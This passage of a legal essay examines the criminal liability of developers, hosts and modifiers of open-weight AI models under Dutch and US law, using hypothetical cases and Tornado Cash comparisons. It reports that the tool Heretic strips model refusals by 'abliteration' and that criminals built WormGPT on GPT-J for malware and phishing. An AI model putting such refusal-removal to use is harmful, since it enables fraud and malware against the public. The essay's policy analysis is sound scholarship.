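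No charges appear to have followed. Florida has also brought a civil suit, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. In a separate civil case about the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer that released its weights for download could make that argument more easily, because it would have no conversations to read.

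Uthmeier has since called for a new law with heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. That suggests he does not expect existing law to be enough.

### A thousand misuses in ten million downloads

Suppose a laboratory called Linden publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. People download them 10 million times, and one download in 10,000 leads to a crime, so the expected number of crimes is 1,000. Linden can be practically certain that somebody will commit a crime with its model, even though any particular download has a 99.99% chance of not leading to one.

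In the Dutch Tornado Cash case, almost 30% of the Ether came from a hack. That is nearly 3,000 times Linden's share, although the comparison is rough because the Dutch figure measures money and Linden's measures downloads.

The judges who convicted Pertsev hardly needed to choose between the chance for each deposit and the chance across all deposits, because almost 30% could satisfy the test for conditional intent either way. That choice decides Linden's case. Linden meets this part of the test if the chance across all downloads counts, but falls far short if the chance for each download counts.

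Under Dutch law, prosecutors could not establish conditional intent by arguing that one chance in 10,000 is too high when the crime could be a pandemic. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that what counts as a considerable chance does not depend on how serious the consequence is. In 2005 it overturned the conviction of a man with HIV who had had unprotected sex, because the chance of infection was ordinarily too small. A tiny risk of catastrophe may still be an excellent reason to forbid a release.

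The share of misuse matters more than the number. Suppose a supplier advertises a different model on a fraud forum, 2,000 people download it, and half of them use it to defraud someone. That is also 1,000 misuses, but at that rate the supplier could hardly deny having known there was a considerable chance of misuse.

In a real case, nobody would know these figures. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a hosting company can serve a million customers from one copy, while a researcher may download a copy and never run it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that developers cannot monitor what people ask models running on their own computers. Prosecutors pursuing Linden would therefore have to estimate the criminal share from police reports and forum posts, which contain much more about misuse than about the harmless uses that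 make up the majority.

### Which offences fit a released model

The Dutch reasoning applies best to offences that the law defines by an effect the software itself produces, such as concealing the origin of money or producing illegal images or obscene text, because a prosecutor can argue that the software caused the forbidden result.

Even then, the reasoning fits published weights less well than it fits a pool. A pool conceals money because its makers put it into operation on Ethereum. Linden's model produces an image only after somebody has installed it on a computer, asked for the image and perhaps removed the refusals, so the user is a much more obvious producer than Linden. The reasoning applies better to a company that runs the model, as AlienChat's developers did.

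Offences that require a particular result or victim are the hardest to apply to releasing model weights. A prosecutor must connect the accused to a particular death for murder, or to a deceived victim for fraud. When someone breaks into a hospital's network, the attacker chooses the hospital, the moment and the method, and the model's developer chooses none of them. Even if the model wrote the code, the attacker might have found the same code elsewhere.

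American prosecutors can sometimes avoid having to prove intent by charging recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, discusses Ford's prosecution for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known of the defect and chosen to save money rather than fix it, but the jury acquitted the company.

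A California court convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored about 30 earlier incidents involving the dogs and repeated advice to muzzle them. The guide infers that an AI developer might be liable if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and refused to adopt workable safeguards. But Knoller could have muzzled her dogs at any time, whereas Linden cannot control copies of the model after release. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that Linden received the warnings before releasing the model or a later version of it.

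Some laws punish the supply of criminal tools, so prosecutors don't need to identify a victim. Article 139d of the Dutch Criminal Code covers anyone who makes or distributes a device designed or adapted mainly for certain computer crimes, if their purpose is that someone uses it to commit such a crime. The offence does not require a completed attack. However, a general-purpose model is not designed mainly for hacking, and conditional intent is not enough for this offence. A British bill introduced in 2025 proposed a similar offence for AI models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Such laws suit model weights better than theft or money-laundering offences do, because they describe what the supplier does.

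### Publishing weights with safeguards and doing nothing more

Linden trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it, publishes the weights and moves on to other work. It has no hosted service and receives no reports.

Linden would probably not be a perpetrator under the Dutch judges' reasoning. They attributed the concealment of stolen Ether to Pertsev because Tornado Cash did what its makers had designed it to do. Linden designed its model to refuse, so if a criminal first strips out the refusals, the result depends on a change that Linden tried to prevent. The prosecutor could answer that Linden chose to make the release irreversible, as Pertsev had chosen to give up control of the pools. That choice leaves Linden unable to stop the crime, but it does not make the crime Linden's own act.

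Aiding is a more natural charge. Under Dutch law, it includes intentionally supplying the means for a crime in advance, and conditional intent is enough. Linden does not meet that standard, because no ordinary download carries a considerable chance of a crime.

The safeguards themselves offer weaker protection. Michigan Public described a free tool called Heretic that removes a model's refusals with two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes. The method, known as abliteration, alters the weights that produce refusals. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Linden therefore cannot sincerely claim that its model's refusals will stop a determined criminal, just as Pertsev could not sincerely claim that the sanctions screen would.

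Refusals still stop careless or lazy users, and they are evidence of how Linden wanted its model to be used. Some developers may get better protection from filtering their training data. Early research suggests that leaving out material on biological weapons makes dangerous answers less frequent, and a user cannot recover missing knowledge just by removing refusals.

US law protects Linden because it has not agreed with anyone to commit a crime and does not intend to help one. The timing of its release also protects it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which involved a shooting at a drug deal, the Supreme Court required an accomplice to know about the gun while he could still walk away, and Linden can no longer walk away from a release it made last year.

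Nobel and colleagues mention a real example, WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open-weight model GPT-J. EleutherAI, a research group, had released GPT-J in 2021, two years before WormGPT appeared. Here too, a prosecutor would have much stronger grounds for charging WormGPT's sellers than for charging EleutherAI.

### Selling access, issuing updates and receiving reports

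Suppose Linden also sells access to the model on its own servers, publishes an improved version every few months and runs an address for reports of misuse. It matters a great deal whether a report concerns a customer of the hosted service or someone with a downloaded copy.

If a bank reports that a named customer is using the hosted model to write phishing emails, Linden can look at the customer's requests and close the account. If Linden confirms the report but keeps taking the customer's money, a Dutch court could find conditional intent for the frauds that follow, because Linden would know of a considerable chance that this customer will commit another fraud, whatever the other customers do.

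Linden could even become a perpetrator of an offence defined by the model's output. Under Dutch law, someone who does not physically commit an act can still be its perpetrator if they had the power to decide whether it took place and accepted it. A company that runs the model has that power over each account. For fraud, though, aiding describes Linden's role better, because the customer deceives the victim.

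Linden can't switch off a downloaded copy when someone reports its misuse. But the report adds to what Linden knows, and prosecutors may use it to argue that Linden accepted misuse when it published the next version. If Linden has received 500 credible reports after 10 million downloads, they prove that misuse happens and that many cases probably go unreported, but not that the next download is likely to be criminal.

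American law requires more than knowledge of a user's crime to hold even the hosted service's operator liable for aiding it. Just Security's guide compares two prosecutions, one of them against FedEx. In 2014 the government charged the company with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that officials had repeatedly warned it. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and the drug agents who spoke with it regularly had never told it to stop shipping for any of them.

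Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording and taught advertisers how to get around the site's rules. Two managers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more.

The guide uses these cases to highlight three factors, which are how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. By those factors, Linden is much closer to FedEx than to Backpage. It would move towards Backpage if a salesperson told the phishing customer how to word requests so that the model would not refuse them.

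Routine updates, which help criminals only as they help everyone else, add little to the case against Linden.

### Publishing a stronger version after a warning

The police give Linden convincing evidence that a named ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment, uses its model every day. Two months later, Linden publishes a version that is much better at finding flaws in software.

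This is the hardest of the five cases because Linden released the new version after it knew. The founders of Tornado Cash learned of the Axie Infinity theft too late to keep the money out of the pools, but Linden could have withheld the new version, delayed it or offered it only through a hosted service.

The warning also changes the relevant probability. If the group has used every earlier version, there may be a 90% chance that it will use this one, even if perhaps only one download in 10,000 is still criminal. A Dutch prosecutor would ask the court to consider the group's likely crimes rather than the average download, and could plausibly show that Linden knew there was a considerable chance of those crimes.

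It is less certain that Linden accepted this. Wanting to serve millions of honest users is not a defence, because under Dutch law a person can accept a result without wanting it. Linden would have a better defence if it had added a safeguard it believed would stop the group, or if the police had asked it to continue as usual while they investigated.

Prosecutors would still have to show that the group used the new version in a particular attack and that it helped. If the attack would have gone the same way with the old version, the charge of aiding would be weak. A charge that Linden committed the attack would be weaker still, because the group chose the victim and broke in using its own computers.

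There is a good argument against convicting Linden even if prosecutors prove all this. If Linden were guilty, a group of criminals could make every later release a crime simply by using the model openly. The developer cannot refuse a single downloader, so it could comply only by withholding its work from everyone. German courts, facing a similar problem with everyday business services, generally convict a helper who knew that his customer was bent on crime, but not one who merely thought it possible, unless the risk was very high. That rule would protect Linden if it had heard only vague rumours, but not if the police had given it solid evidence.

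American federal law requires purpose, and publishing for everyone is weak evidence of a purpose to help one gang. The drug company in *Direct Sales* had encouraged its suspicious customer to buy more and could have refused him alone. Linden did not encourage the gang and could not have refused it alone. Evidence that Linden had messaged the gang privately or added a feature at its request would change the outcome.

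Some other offences don't require the supplier to want the crime to succeed. In New York, a person is guilty of criminal facilitation if they give someone the means to commit a crime, believing it probable that the recipient intends to commit one, and the means in fact help the recipient to commit a felony. The basic offence is only a misdemeanour, but it fits this case better than ordinary aiding does. Linden would argue that it had aided the public and not "a person", and no court seems to have applied the law to published weights.

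If the group were on the US government's list of terrorist organisations, prosecutors could use the ban on knowingly providing such organisations with support. They could do so without proving that Linden wanted to further any attack, but they would have to argue that uploading a file for anyone to download provides support to that organisation. The Supreme Court's emphasis on coordination in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* makes that argument difficult. Sanctions on a listed group raise the similar question of whether a public upload is a service to it.

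### Removing the refusals and advertising to fraudsters

Max, who has no connection with Linden, downloads the weights, removes the model's refusals and uploads the result under a new name. He then advertises it on a fraud forum as a model that will write convincing fake letters from banks.

Max has gone much further than the Tornado Cash founders. His advertisement shows whom he wants as customers, so a court would hardly need to rely on conditional intent. Once a customer defrauds somebody with the model, Max is very likely guilty of aiding the fraud in both countries. Like Backpage's managers, he adapted his product for criminals and sold it to them for that use.

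Max is not automatically a perpetrator. Fraud requires somebody to deceive a victim, and he may never learn who the victims are. A Dutch court could convict him as a co-perpetrator if he worked closely with a customer, for instance by choosing targets or taking a share of the money. In the United States, a conspiracy charge requires an agreement. An anonymous download would be weak evidence of one, but messages in which a customer explains his plan and Max helps him set up the model would be much stronger.

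The case against Max rests mostly on his advertisement. Removing refusals has legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of attacks, so the alteration alone should not be enough for criminal liability. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told NPR that AI models are tools and that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Max's advertisement is evidence of his intent because he wrote it, but a stranger's recommendation is not evidence of Weidmann's.

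Chinese courts have convicted people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, according to OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026). It is unclear whether those tools used open weights. Either way, the sellers were closer to Max than to the developer of a general-purpose model, because they supplied tools and tutorials for conduct that Chinese law forbids.

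Linden's position hardly changes. It published the model that Max altered, but his advertisement is evidence only of his own purpose. If anything, the fact that Max had to remove the refusals helps Linden, because it shows that the original was less suitable for fraud.

### Hosting the files

A platform stores both Linden's original model and Max's version, along with hundreds of thousands of others. It did not train them and does not run them.

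The hosting platform would not normally be a perpetrator, because it neither designed the models nor produces their output. Its knowledge depends on what people tell it. If it has never heard of Max's advertisement, it has no reason to single out his file, and a model's lack of refusals is not evidence of a crime. If the police send the platform the advertisement and proof of several frauds, and it leaves the file up for months, a Dutch court could find that it accepted a considerable chance of more fraud.

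Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal content that users store with it if it has no actual knowledge of the illegality, or acts quickly once it does. It is hard to decide whether a model file is itself illegal content, but nobody has to remove an ordinary model merely because criminals use it.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from much liability for what their users post, but it does not limit federal criminal law. Federal prosecutors would still have to prove that the platform meant to help the fraudsters, and a host that treats all uploads alike is in a similar position to FedEx. The evidence of intent would be far stronger if staff had advised Max how to describe his model so that moderators would not notice it.

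Platforms can act before anyone accuses them. According to the International AI Safety Report, which Michigan Public cites, they can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That would stop new downloads from the most convenient source, but it would not remove copies from people's computers.

Two Chinese civil copyright rulings suggest how courts might judge a platform's precautions. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a Shanghai court held a user liable in November 2025 for copying a character but cleared the AI platform, because it had a complaint procedure and no evidence showed it was at fault. A Hangzhou court had earlier held another platform liable after its users shared models trained to draw the superhero Ultraman. Failing to take reasonable care can be enough for this kind of civil liability, but it does not prove that a host intended to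 help with fraud.

### No equivalent of section 1960

Under section 1960, prosecutors could convict Storm without proving that he wanted the thieves to succeed. Neither the United States nor the Netherlands has a comparable crime for publishing AI models or selling access to them.

The EU comes closest to a general system of duties. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with a very large amount of computing power must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce serious risks, even if it publishes the weights. But the developer does not need a licence, and the penalty is an administrative fine.

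Max would probably escape these duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies somebody else's model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses almost none. It makes sense to exempt small companies that adapt a model to their own needs, but the rule also exempts people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

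American duties are lighter. California's 2025 frontier AI law, S.B. 53, relies on civil penalties. The federal government has a voluntary programme for reviewing new models, which apparently excludes open weights (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Export controls can require a licence to send some technology abroad, but they depend on where it goes, not on whether its supplier knows of crimes committed with it.

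If a legislature copied section 1960(b)(1)(C) for AI, the law would most naturally apply to a company that sold hosted access and knew it had criminal customers. The law would need to say how much the company must know and what it should do once it knows. Any company with millions of customers knows that some of them are criminals, so a law that required only this knowledge would make almost every large AI company guilty.

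The table below assumes that ordinary downloads are rarely misused and that prosecutors can prove the facts of each case.

| Case | Perpetrator on the Dutch reasoning | Conditional intent | US aiding or conspiracy | Licensing duty like section 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory publishes weights with safeguards and does nothing more | Very unlikely | No | No | None |
| It also sells hosted access, issues updates and receives reports | Possible for what its hosted model produces, unlikely for downloaded copies | Possible for hosted customers it knows to be criminals | Unlikely without special help for criminals | None |
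| It publishes a stronger version after a warning about a named group | Unlikely, with aiding the better charge | Plausible for that group's crimes | Doubtful, though New York's facilitation offence might fit | None |
| Somebody removes the refusals and advertises to fraudsters | Only if he works closely with them, otherwise an aider | Yes | Aiding is likely once a fraud occurs, while conspiracy needs an agreement | None |
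| A platform hosts the files | Very unlikely | Only after specific warnings that it ignores | Unlikely unless it deliberately helps criminals | None |

### Control, openness and the decision to release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the decisions they control. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release, platforms for the information and security checks they provide, companies for what the products they build may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with drink-driving laws, which restrict drivers but can also make a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

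This approach explains why hosting a model carries more criminal risk than releasing its weights for download. A host, like a bartender, can see the customer and refuse further service, while the publisher of weights never meets the person who runs them. One objection is that a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control, as the Dutch judges accused Pertsev of doing. Buytaert answers that the developer still controls the decision to release.

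Özcan and colleagues focus on the decision to release the weights. Because nobody can recall them afterwards, they would make the degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that releasing a model makes available every ability that others can later draw out of it, including through malicious fine-tuning. He notes that the most effective ways to draw out those abilities may become clear only after release.

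That last point makes release an awkward basis for a criminal charge. Before publication, the developer has the most power to prevent harm but knows the least about what people will do. The Tornado Cash founders were in the same position in May 2020. A regulator can deal with this uncertainty by requiring tests and delaying publication, but a criminal court has to decide what the developer actually knew and accepted.

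Buytaert would let governments block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold, but he expected one to. MacCarthy goes further and would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety review. He answers the objection that weights spread within minutes by pointing out that most people rely on platforms and cloud companies that American law can reach. This answer is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for a well-organised criminal group, which needs only one copy of the weights.

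Other scholars, writing about civil liability, object to giving open models special treatment. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers to an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. Courts came to reject that doctrine because a generous purpose does not excuse carelessness. Nobel and his colleagues find it perverse that, under the present rules, a developer that publishes dangerous weights and gives up all control may face less legal risk than one that publishes its safety tests, which a victim's lawyer could use as evidence.

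The civil proposals do not transfer directly to criminal law. Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken all reasonable care. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for that theft would discourage a very useful product. But he also thinks it is indefensible for developers never to pay for misuse they foreseeably enabled, so he prefers negligence, under which liability depends on whether they took reasonable care.

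Negligence can take account of the total expected harm across all downloads, which conditional intent leaves out. If each of Linden's 1,000 expected misuses causes €5,000 of damage, the total is €5 million. If a €200,000 change to the training data would prevent half of that, Linden should probably make the change, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 downloads are innocent. A victim could argue that failing to make it was careless, but a prosecutor could not use the same calculation to prove that Linden had accepted a considerable chance of any particular crime.

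Ramakrishnan stresses that civil liability has its own drawback. If a developer's knowledge of a danger helps victims win damages, developers have a reason not to look for dangers or report them. Criminal law would strengthen that incentive, because a safety test that reveals a serious risk could become evidence of intent, and engineers fear prison more than damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate the risks before release.
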